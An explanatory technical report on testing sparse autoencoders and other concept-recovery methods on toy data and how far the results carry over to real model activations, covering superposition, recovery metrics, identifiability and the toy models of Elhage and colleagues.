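# Toy models as tests of concept-recovery methods, and how far their results hold for real model activations

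## Concepts in model activations and the methods that look for them

Concept-recovery methods are techniques for listing what a trained neural network represents about its input, using only its activations, the numbers it computes while processing that input. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain what networks do by studying their internal computations. The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few learned components. There is no known correct list of concepts for a large language model, so researchers often test these methods on toy models, which are artificial data sources or very small networks whose concepts and statistics the experimenter sets. Some findings from toy models hold for real networks and others do not.

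A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token. These vectors are called activations, and they are easy to obtain. Vision models compute them for patches of an image. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an early SAE study, examined Pythia-70M, a small open model whose activations have 512 entries each. Those entries presumably encode concepts, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "is a verb" or "mentions December". The literature mostly calls concepts "features", but it uses the same word for the directions an experimenter builds into artificial data and for the units an SAE learns. This report calls those directions ground-truth features and those units latents.

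Each entry of the activation vector corresponds to one neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so the search for concepts has moved from single neurons to directions in the whole space of activations.

### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that each concept is a direction in activation space, and that an activation is a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present:

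$$x \approx \sum_i c_i\, g_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $g_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, and $c_i$ is the concept's strength on this input, which is zero for most concepts most of the time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which did much to popularise the idea, explains that only the step from concept strengths to the activation has to be linear, meaning a weighted sum. Whether a passage mentions December, for example, may be a very complicated function of the text.

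A case with two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let "is a verb" have the direction (1, 0) and "mentions December" the direction (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. A token that is a verb with strength 2, in a passage that mentions December with strength 1, gets the activation

$$2\,(1,\,0) + 1\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (2.6,\ 0.8).$$

The natural way to measure a concept's strength in an activation is to take the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction. For "is a verb", this gives 2.6, although the true strength is 2. The extra 0.6 comes from the December concept, because the two concepts' directions overlap. Researchers call this interference.

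If we add a third concept, "is in French", with the direction (0, 1), three concepts share two dimensions. This is called superposition, which means representing more concepts than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a stricter definition, which also appears in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). It requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every concept's value to a stated accuracy, so it excludes overlap that destroys this information.

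The third concept makes the activation ambiguous. The activation (2.6, 0.8) is also 2.6 times "is a verb" plus 0.8 times "is in French". Both descriptions are exact and use two concepts, so we can't tell from the two numbers which is correct.

Real activations have far more dimensions than the two-dimensional example. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues use this fact to argue that superposition causes little interference. If only a few concepts are active at a time, their small overlaps seldom add up to much. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa and colleagues, 2025) includes these conditions in the hypothesis: there are many more directions than dimensions, no two overlap by more than some small $\varepsilon$, and at most $k$ are active on any input. The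 directions in the two-dimensional example overlap by much more than a small $\varepsilon$, which is why its ambiguity is so easy to see.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. For an SAE to produce a complete inventory of concepts as single directions, something close to the strong version must be true, and the survey lists counterexamples to it. Finding one useful direction requires only the weak version, which is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues consider the hypothesis testable only once someone specifies the model, layer, concept and dataset.

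### From sparse coding to the sparse autoencoder

Suppose the hypothesis holds well enough. The task is then to find the directions from a large pile of activations, with no labels. Sparse coding, an older technique from neuroscience and signal processing, poses it as an optimisation problem. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, state it as

$$\min_{D,\; z \ge 0}\ \sum_x \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\, R(z).$$

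The columns of the dictionary $D$ are candidate directions, of length at most 1, and there are usually many more of them than dimensions. Each activation has its own code $z$, which gives the amount of each direction in the sum. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises large codes, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The usual choice for $R$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the entries of $z$. In the example above, the December account has an L1 norm of 2 + 1 = 3 and the French account 2.6 + 0.8 = 3.4, so the penalty favours December. This is correct only by luck, because if the passage had been in French, the activation would have been the same and the penalty would still have favoured December.

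Sparse coding has to solve a small optimisation problem for every activation. An SAE replaces that with one layer of a network, the encoder, which computes the code in a single pass:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = D z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix and adds a bias, which yields one number per latent, its pre-activation. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets most of these to zero. The latents that remain above zero are active, and their average number per input is the L0. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its value, to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

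$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $S$ is a sparsity penalty and the last term, which some variants omit, revives latents that have stopped firing altogether.

A one-pass encoder is cruder than an iterative solver and may miss the best code. Shi and colleagues report an argument for accepting this limitation. The model's next layer can read the activation only with simple operations, so the model may be unable to use a concept that takes an iterative solver to recover. The argument is reasonable, but its proponents did not test it.

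### How the variants choose active latents

SAE designs differ mostly in how they determine which latents are active. The original design combines the L1 penalty with ReLU, which keeps positive pre-activations and sets negative ones to zero. The penalty increases with the size of each value as well as with the number of active latents, so it has the known side effect of shrinking all the values.

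*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAEs that use the JumpReLU activation function. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and outputs the pre-activation unchanged if it is above the threshold, and zero if it is below. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. Since this count has no useful gradient, training uses an approximate gradient near the threshold.

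*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the sparsity penalty with TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) defines a variant that keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ activations, so one input may use many latents and another very few. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch comparison so that the code for a token doesn't depend on which other tokens are in the batch.

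Matryoshka SAEs change the loss and can borrow any of these selection rules. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, fix a series of nested dictionary sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and require the first $m_1$ latents to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

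Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Because the early latents must reconstruct the activation without the later ones, they tend to learn broad concepts ("punctuation mark") and leave narrow ones ("comma") to the later latents.

The Matching Pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues has no separate encoder and picks latents one at a time. It selects the direction with the largest projection onto the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the process on the residual, so each choice depends on the earlier ones.

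The earlier example shows how much the rule matters. If an SAE has three latents with exactly the right decoder directions, and its encoder takes plain dot products with those directions, the pre-activations for (2.6, 0.8) are 2.6, 2.2 and 0.8.

| Rule | "is a verb" | "mentions December" | "is in French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU, no bias | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| ReLU, bias of −0.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0 |
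| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Matching Pursuit, two steps | 2.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

Plain ReLU gives "is in French" a positive value even though the concept is absent. A negative bias removes this false positive but also lowers the other two values. JumpReLU and TopK avoid this lowering and select the right two concepts, but give both values that are too high. Matching Pursuit selects "is a verb" first, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.8), and then selects "is in French" because it fits this remainder best. The resulting reconstruction is perfect even though the second concept is wrong.

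A trained encoder can do better than plain dot products. For example, the encoder row (1, −0.75) cancels the leakage from December and gives exactly 2 for the verb. But no linear encoder in two dimensions can cancel all the leakage among three concepts, so with superposition the nonlinearity always has to remove some of it.

### Probes, which need labels

Linear probes are an older and simpler way to find a concept, but they require knowing which concept to look for. Researchers collect inputs with and without the property, label them, and fit a linear function that predicts the label from the activation. The function's weights give a direction along which the property can be read.

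Unlike an SAE, a probe can only detect concepts that someone has already labelled, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants an inventory of a model's concepts. But the concept a probe detects is known from the start, whereas someone still has to work out what each SAE latent represents. Shi and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows that a property can be read from the activation, but not that the model uses it. Showing use requires intervening on the activation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. They also caution that a failed linear probe does not prove the property is absent, since a nonlinear probe may succeed. Probes are still valuable for evaluating SAEs, because if a probe easily reads a property that no latent tracks, the SAE has missed information that was in the activation.

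### What counts as the right answer

Cunningham and colleagues modeled each activation as a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth" directions and used an SAE to find them. In a real language model, training produced these directions, if they exist, and left no record of them apart from the weights, so nobody can look them up to check the SAE's results. Reconstruction error can't replace that check, as the last row of the table shows.

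The difficulty is partly one of definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The first allows arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", and the second excludes anything a network has discovered but people have not. They leaned towards the third but conceded that it is slightly circular. So even a researcher with unlimited access to a model would not know exactly which features a method should recover. In practice, according to Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, researchers using synthetic data can compare a learned dictionary with the one that generated the data, while those studying a language model have to argue for their interpretation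 of each latent.

Researchers have responded by testing the methods on three kinds of data. Hindupur and colleagues used all three in one paper, so their set-ups serve as examples.

Experimenters generate toy data with a procedure they choose. In the common version, which *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses at large scale, the experimenter fixes a set of directions, decides how often each one is active and which tend to occur together, draws random strengths, and adds up the scaled directions. Hindupur and colleagues instead made each concept a cloud of points with a chosen position and number of dimensions. In both cases the experimenter knows every concept and exactly where it is present, but assumes that real activations resemble the toy data. In *SynthSAEBench* the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this an advantage,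 because a method that fails under the conditions it was designed for is unlikely to work elsewhere. That inference is sound as long as the toy data are not harder than real data in some other respect, for example because their concepts overlap more.

Semi-synthetic data are the activations of a network trained on a task whose relevant concepts are known. Hindupur and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on strings from an artificial grammar in which every token has a definite part of speech. Board games such as chess and Othello serve the same purpose, because the rules determine the state of the board after every move. The experimenter can label each input with certainty, but the network learns its own way of representing the concepts, so the true directions are unknown. The experimenter also assumes that the listed concepts match the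 ones the network encodes. A network trained on Othello might encode a disc as black or white, or as belonging to the player whose turn it is, and the rules do not determine which. It may also encode concepts that the experimenter has not listed.

Naturalistic data are the activations of an ordinary model on ordinary text or images. Hindupur and colleagues ran DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, on photographs from ten classes, including French horns and gas pumps. The photographs have human labels, but the concepts the model uses are unknown. Scoring an SAE against the labels assumes that the model divides images up the same way, yet a model could do well on such photographs with concepts like "brass" or "outdoors" that match no class.

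Each step towards realism gives the experimenter less control. With toy data, an experimenter can double the correlation between two concepts while holding everything else fixed, and measure the effect on the SAE. With a grammar, they can change the strings, but this may also change the network's whole representation. With an ordinary model, they can mostly just choose which layer to examine and which text to feed in. Having less control makes a poor score harder to interpret. On toy data, a poor score means that the method did not find what was there. On semi-synthetic data, it may also mean that the network never represented the concept, which a probe can help to check. On naturalistic data, it may also mean that the label never matched one of the model's concepts.

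## What it means to recover a concept

To recover a concept, an SAE has to learn a latent whose decoder vector points in the concept's direction and which is active on the inputs where the concept is present. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, call these direction recovery and activation recovery. An SAE can achieve one without the other. Training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and doesn't directly reward either kind of recovery.

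Researchers usually measure reconstruction by explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. An SAE scores 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly, and 0 if it does no better than always outputting the average activation. The formula doesn't include the ground-truth features, so the score can't measure whether the decoder directions match them.

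Suppose, for example, that two ground-truth features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and always fire together with equal strength $s$. Every activation is then $(s, s)$, and an SAE can rebuild all of them using a single latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) and value $1.41s$. The SAE's explained variance is 1, but the latent's cosine similarity with each feature is only 0.71. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.) The merged latent also has a lower sparsity penalty than two separate latents would, with an L0 of 1 instead of 2 and an L1 norm of $1.41s$ instead of $2s$. More training on the usual loss will therefore not separate the two features.

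### Scoring an SAE against the truth

With toy data, the experimenter can compare the decoder directions $d_j$ with the true directions $g_i$. The simplest comparison takes each ground-truth feature and finds the latent most similar to it:

$$r_i = \max_j \frac{\langle g_i, d_j\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

The average of $r_i$ over the features is the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). An MMCS of 0.7 could mean that the SAE found 70% of the features perfectly or that it found all of them badly, so the distribution of $r_i$ is worth looking at too. One latent can also be the best match for several features, as the merged latent is in the example. Surplus latents don't affect the score, whether they are duplicates or match nothing.

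The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows each latent only one partner. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took it from independent component analysis, an older technique for separating mixed signals. For $L$ latents and $N$ features,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\ \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|\langle g_i, d_j\rangle|}{\|g_i\|\,\|d_j\|},$$

where $M$ ranges over all the ways of pairing features with latents one to one. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing without trying them all. The average covers only $\min(L,N)$ pairs, so a small SAE can score 1 and still miss most of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features of their benchmark, and a perfect MCC there would leave three quarters of the features without a latent. The absolute value is a smaller problem. It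 counts a latent that points exactly the wrong way as a perfect match, although a latent whose value is never negative can't stand in for such a feature.

To catch duplicates, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report uniqueness. For each latent they find the most similar feature, $i^*(j)$, and count how many different features come up:

$$\text{Uniqueness} = \frac{|\{\,i^*(j) : j = 1,\dots,L\,\}|}{L}$$

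This does not measure how good the matches are. On their benchmark, 4,096 random directions would score about 0.88, because few of them would share a nearest feature.

All these measures concern directions. For activation recovery, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector of its most similar feature. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and

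$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

They average this score over latents, which leaves out any feature that isn't some latent's nearest match. The score also depends on the threshold for firing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count any value above zero, whereas Peng and colleagues allow a separate threshold for each latent, so weak false positives aren't penalized. Common features also inflate the score. If a feature is present on 40% of inputs, a latent that fires on every input gets an F1 of 0.57.

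The merged latent fires exactly when its matched feature does, so its F1 is 1, and its uniqueness is also 1. Only the two cosine measures, at 0.71, indicate a problem.

### The first recovery test

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) reported the first test of this kind on an SAE in their interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and made about five active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some directions were active more often than others, and some tended to be active together. They used the original SAE design, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, and scored it by MMCS.

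The SAE recovered the features almost completely, which slightly surprised the researchers. They had thought it plausible that an SAE would reconstruct well while learning the wrong directions. This did happen when the L1 penalty was too weak, and they warned that reconstruction loss alone can't identify a good SAE. Penalty coefficients between about 0.03 and 0.3 worked, as did dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as features, although larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* reports an independent replication and mentions two others.

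They then tried the method on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. The model's true directions were unknown, so they computed the MMCS between pairs of learned dictionaries of different sizes. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two dictionaries that agree are probably both right. On the toy data, agreement peaked near the correct size and penalty. On the language model it stayed much lower and had no clear peak. The number of dead latents begins to rise on toy data once the dictionary is too large, but on the language model even the largest dictionaries had none, so the count couldn't indicate the correct size either. Sharkey and colleagues took this as very weak evidence that the model had over 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure, because readers made too much of it.

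A follow-up in early 2023 brought the two sets of results much closer together. In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used toy data with eight times as many features as dimensions, and a tiny language model whose activations had 64 entries. The accompanying post, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, attributes the earlier mismatch to severely undertrained SAEs. That explanation may well be right, but the follow-up also changed both the toy data and the language model, so the better match doesn't single out undertraining as the cause. The match also didn't show that the SAE had recovered the model's concepts. Some latents had a clear meaning, such as the full stop after "Mr" or "Dr", but another responded to both "rational" and "terrorist".

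### When the data determine the dictionary

If the data had contained one concept with the direction (0.71, 0.71), the activations would have been identical. No method could have told the two cases apart, so the merged latent is not a failure of the SAE. A dictionary is identifiable if no other equally sparse dictionary fits the data, apart from versions that only reorder or rescale its directions.

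In the example, the two features are identifiable only if each sometimes fires without the other. Suppose (1, 0) sometimes fires alone but (0, 1) never does. Then a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) explains every input with a single latent, while the true features need two whenever both fire. When features are only partly correlated, what the SAE learns depends on its size and sparsity.

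Dictionary-learning theory adds two general conditions. One concerns the directions themselves. Suppose each input has at most $k$ active features, so that its code is $k$-sparse. The spark condition requires that two different $k$-sparse codes never give the same activation:

$$Df = Df' \ \Rightarrow\ f = f' \quad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } f, f'.$$

This holds exactly when every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent, so the space needs at least $2k$ dimensions. The three concepts "is a verb", "mentions December" and "is in French" broke this condition because two of them could be active at once and the space had only two dimensions. That is why the activation (2.6, 0.8) had two equally sparse explanations.

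The other condition is that the data show enough combinations of features. In the theorem that Song and colleagues adapt, a suitable set of

$$k\binom{N}{k}^2$$

inputs is enough to fix the dictionary. This is a very large number. For 16 features with three active at a time it is 940,800, and for 3,200 features with 20 active it is about $10^{105}$. Fortunately, recovery in practice takes far fewer. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 inputs from 16 features in eight dimensions, three active at a time, and a TopK SAE reached an MCC of 0.97. A standard SAE reached 0.63.

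They argue that TopK does well because it meets the theorem's requirements. It enforces exact sparsity, training reduces reconstruction error, and the spark condition holds if the encoder recovers every $k$-sparse code from its decoded output. This proves that two *perfect* TopK SAEs would agree, but not that training produces a perfect one. Nothing in the loss requires the encoder to recover combinations of latents that never occur in the data.

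Peng and colleagues prove a broader kind of uniqueness. They assume a quantitative version of the spark condition, in which different sparse codes give activations that differ by some minimum amount. They also assume rich data, meaning that for every set of $K$ concepts, where $K$ is the largest number that any input needs, the activations using that set fill the space it spans instead of lying on a few lower-dimensional slices. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ latents per input, and a dictionary with fewer directions than the true one must use at least $2K$ latents on some inputs. The two-feature example breaks the second assumption because its activations lie on a line instead of filling the plane, so one merged latent can replace two.

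For a real model, the linear representation hypothesis alone does not guarantee that there is one correct dictionary. The concepts must also occur in varied enough combinations, which nobody can check directly. Even if the data determine the dictionary, training may not find it. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and found that only 30% of the latents were shared between runs with different random seeds.

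### Good reconstruction without recovery

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how far reconstruction and recovery can diverge. Their toy data had 3,200 ground-truth features with random directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension. They chose this ratio because SAEs for real models often have at least 32 latents per dimension, while earlier toy tests typically had about two features per dimension. Each feature fired independently with a strength near 1, and on average 20 were active per input.

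They used two frequency settings. In one, every feature fired on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, frequencies had a long tail, as they seem to in language models: the most common features fired on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 316,000. They trained four kinds of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU, TopK and Matryoshka), each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, to match the number of features in the data and the average number active per input.

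They scored each feature by its best cosine $r_i$ and treated a value above 0.8 as recovery. To judge this threshold, we need to know how high the best cosine would be by chance. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have a cosine of at least $t$ with probability at most $e^{-nt^2/2}$. With $L$ random latents, the expected number that reach $t$ is therefore at most $L e^{-nt^2/2}$. This bound falls to one at

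$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln L}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 8.07}{100}} \approx 0.40.$$

A closer calculation puts the typical best match by luck at about 0.35. A given feature's chance of reaching 0.8 by luck is below one in ten billion, so any latent that passes has learned something. The threshold also excludes an equal merger of two perpendicular features, which would score 0.71. It still isn't very strict, because a latent made of 0.8 times one feature plus 0.6 times a perpendicular one just reaches it.

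The chance level varies so much between experiments that a raw cosine is hard to interpret without it. For 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, a realistic size for a small language model, the same formula gives about 0.10. In Song and colleagues' eight-dimensional test, 16 random directions would have an MCC of roughly 0.6, so the standard SAE's 0.63 was barely better than chance, while TopK's 0.97 was a real success. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives a more exact baseline for the best cosine and reports scores as multiples of it, which seems good practice.

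With equal frequencies, BatchTopK explained about 0.67 of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, while TopK recovered 99.9%. With long-tailed frequencies, all four explained about 0.71 of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Explained variance therefore did not show which SAE had found about five times as many features.

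A large dictionary that can use any 20 of its directions for each input can explain much of this variance even if it contains no true directions. The closest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given activation, so subtracting its contribution removes $0.35^2$, or about 12%, of the activation's squared length. If 20 such steps each removed 12% of what was left, only 8% would remain. Later steps remove somewhat less, and a one-pass encoder chooses directions less well than a step-by-step search, so in practice more than 8% would remain.

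TopK scored almost perfectly in the equal-frequency setting, so those data were enough to determine the directions. The other three SAEs must have failed because of how they choose latents or how they were trained. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed number of latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this explanation. The other three may instead have needed more training. Liu found that, on a small network trained on modular arithmetic, an SAE's reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20, while agreement between TopK dictionaries from different seeds kept improving for more than 1,000 epochs. Training that ends when reconstruction levels off may therefore end much too early.

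It isn't clear how general TopK's advantage is. Korznikov and colleagues call it an artifact of the simple set-up, because on real activations TopK SAEs scored little better than versions with partly random, frozen weights. But that comparison used indirect measures, so it gives little evidence about whether TopK found the true directions. TopK again scored highest on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which has correlated and hierarchical features. With 20 active latents, its MMCS was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

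The data Korznikov and colleagues used may be harder in one respect than real activations, though they also argue that, since their features fired independently, more realistic data would only be harder. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, random overlaps disturb the dot product for any one feature by nearly half that feature's own strength. In 2,304 dimensions, the same 20 features would disturb it by about a tenth. Nobody knows how many concepts are active at once in a real model, so we can't infer from the experiment what share of them an SAE recovers. The experiment does show that an SAE can reach an explained variance of 0.7 while recovering almost none of the features.

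### Why frequent concepts come first

In the long-tailed setting, almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. Matryoshka found slightly more of the mid-frequency features but missed some of the most common ones. The bias toward frequent features follows from the loss, because a missing feature adds to the reconstruction error only on inputs where it is present. Missing a feature that is 1,000 times rarer therefore adds about 1,000 times less error. If TopK's 43% were exactly the most frequent features, they would account for nearly 99% of all firings in the data, and missing the other 57% would barely reduce the explained variance.

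The bias is stronger when latents are scarce. Song and colleagues built 800 features in ten groups of 80, gave the groups unequal frequencies, and trained a TopK SAE with only 80 latents. The number of latents each group got grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common as another got about 2.6 times as many. If the nth group is 1/n as common as the first, this rule gives the first group about 38 latents and the tenth group one or two.

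Peng and colleagues prove a related result for dictionaries that are too small. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features except the $m$ most frequent. If no feature always accompanies another, and strengths vary enough, then a dictionary with $m$ latents and a nearly optimal loss recovers every feature with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

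where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary leaves a smaller tail, so the guarantee extends to rarer features. It is a cautious guarantee. If frequencies fall off as the square of a feature's rank, it covers a number of features proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, and in the authors' simulations the dictionaries recovered many more.

The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained had one latent for every feature, so a shortage of latents can't explain their long-tailed result. $T(m)$ is zero in that case, and the theorem would cover even the rarest features if the loss were nearly optimal. But the SAEs left 29% of the variance unexplained, whereas the true dictionary with the right codes would have left none. Their encoders or their training kept them from getting close to that optimum, and they failed to recover the rare features.

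## How concepts are arranged when they outnumber dimensions

The recovery tests described so far used random directions for the ground-truth features. A trained network learns its own directions, and their arrangement determines which concepts interfere with each other. The standard testbed for studying this arrangement is the toy model Elhage and colleagues published in 2022.

The input to the toy is a list $x$ of the strengths of $n$ ground-truth features. Each strength is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independent of all the others. The network squeezes the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m < n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

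$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $h$ plays the part of the activation. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ stands for how much a feature helps with whatever task the network has. An SAE works in the opposite direction, since it starts from activations and has to find the features.

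Without the ReLU, the best such network gives the $m$ most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. This is essentially principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. With the ReLU, the number of features stored depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored only two. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

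### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, called an antipodal pair, two features share a single number $h$, with directions +1 and −1, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. With no bias, the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first feature is active, with strength 0.7, the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which are correct. If the second is also active, with strength 0.5, then $h = 0.2$ and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, so both are wrong by 0.5.

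Errors therefore occur only when both features are active, and each output is then off by the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. If each feature is active with probability $p = 1 - S$ and both have importance 1, the expected loss is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = p^2\left(\tfrac16 + \tfrac16\right) = \tfrac{p^2}{3}.$$

The alternative is to give the whole dimension to one feature and always output the average for the other. The loss is then the variance of the dropped feature:

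$$L_{\text{drop}} = \tfrac{p}{3} - \tfrac{p^2}{4}.$$

The pair has the lower loss whenever $p$ is below 4/7. At $p = 0.05$ its loss is about 19 times lower, because the loss from sharing falls with the square of $p$, while the loss from dropping a feature falls only in proportion to $p$. If the second feature has a tenth of the importance of the first, the threshold drops to 0.16. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance and found the same pattern, with an abrupt switch between dropping the extra feature and storing it.

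The ReLU is essential to this. Shi and colleagues explain that a linear decoder can recover at most half the variance of each feature from $h$, however rare the features are. The ReLU decoder recovers about 97% at $p = 0.05$ and approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

### Pentagons and other polytopes

When only one feature is active, negative interference adds no error, because the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a dot product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart, with a dot product of −0.81. A feature that fires alone with strength 1 therefore contributes −0.81 to two of the other outputs, which the ReLU removes, and 0.31 to the remaining two. The trained networks had slightly negative biases, which reduced this positive interference, and directions slightly longer than 1, which compensated for the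 biases.

To find such shapes in larger networks, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\|w_i\|^4 + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

A feature perpendicular to all the others gets $D_i = 1$, because the sum is zero. A member of an antipodal pair gets 1/2, and a corner of a pentagon gets $1/(1 + 2 \times 0.10 + 2 \times 0.65) = 2/5$. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 (tetrahedron), 2/3 (triangle), 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8 (square antiprism, a twisted cube). These shapes lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interferes only with the few others in its shape.

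The shapes change if the features are unequal. When one of the five features in a pentagon fires less often, the other four move towards it. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the arrangement changes abruptly to two antipodal pairs and the network stops representing the rare feature.

Elhage and colleagues warned that this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to the toy model. They expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the shapes would. Researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI reproduced the geometric results, so they weren't caused by a programming error. But the Redwood group also found that the boundaries between storing and dropping a feature are quite different with other activation functions, which supports the warning.

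### When concepts occur together

The toy's most obviously unrealistic assumption is that features are independent, whereas "Christmas" and "December", for example, often occur in the same passage. Elhage and colleagues also tested simple correlations, using sets of features that were always active together. The networks gave such features perpendicular directions if there was room, and otherwise put them side by side. When capacity was too small for either, they stored a single direction for the whole pair. Features that never occurred together got opposite directions.

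Correlation between inputs also makes the arrangement more reproducible. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained ten toy networks per setting, with three times as many class directions as dimensions, and compared the angles between directions across networks. With uncorrelated inputs, the angles in two networks had a correlation of about 0.17. With correlations linking all the inputs, this rose to between 0.80 and 0.92. When inputs are independent, then, which features end up opposite each other is mostly accidental, so we can infer little about a direction's meaning from its neighbours.

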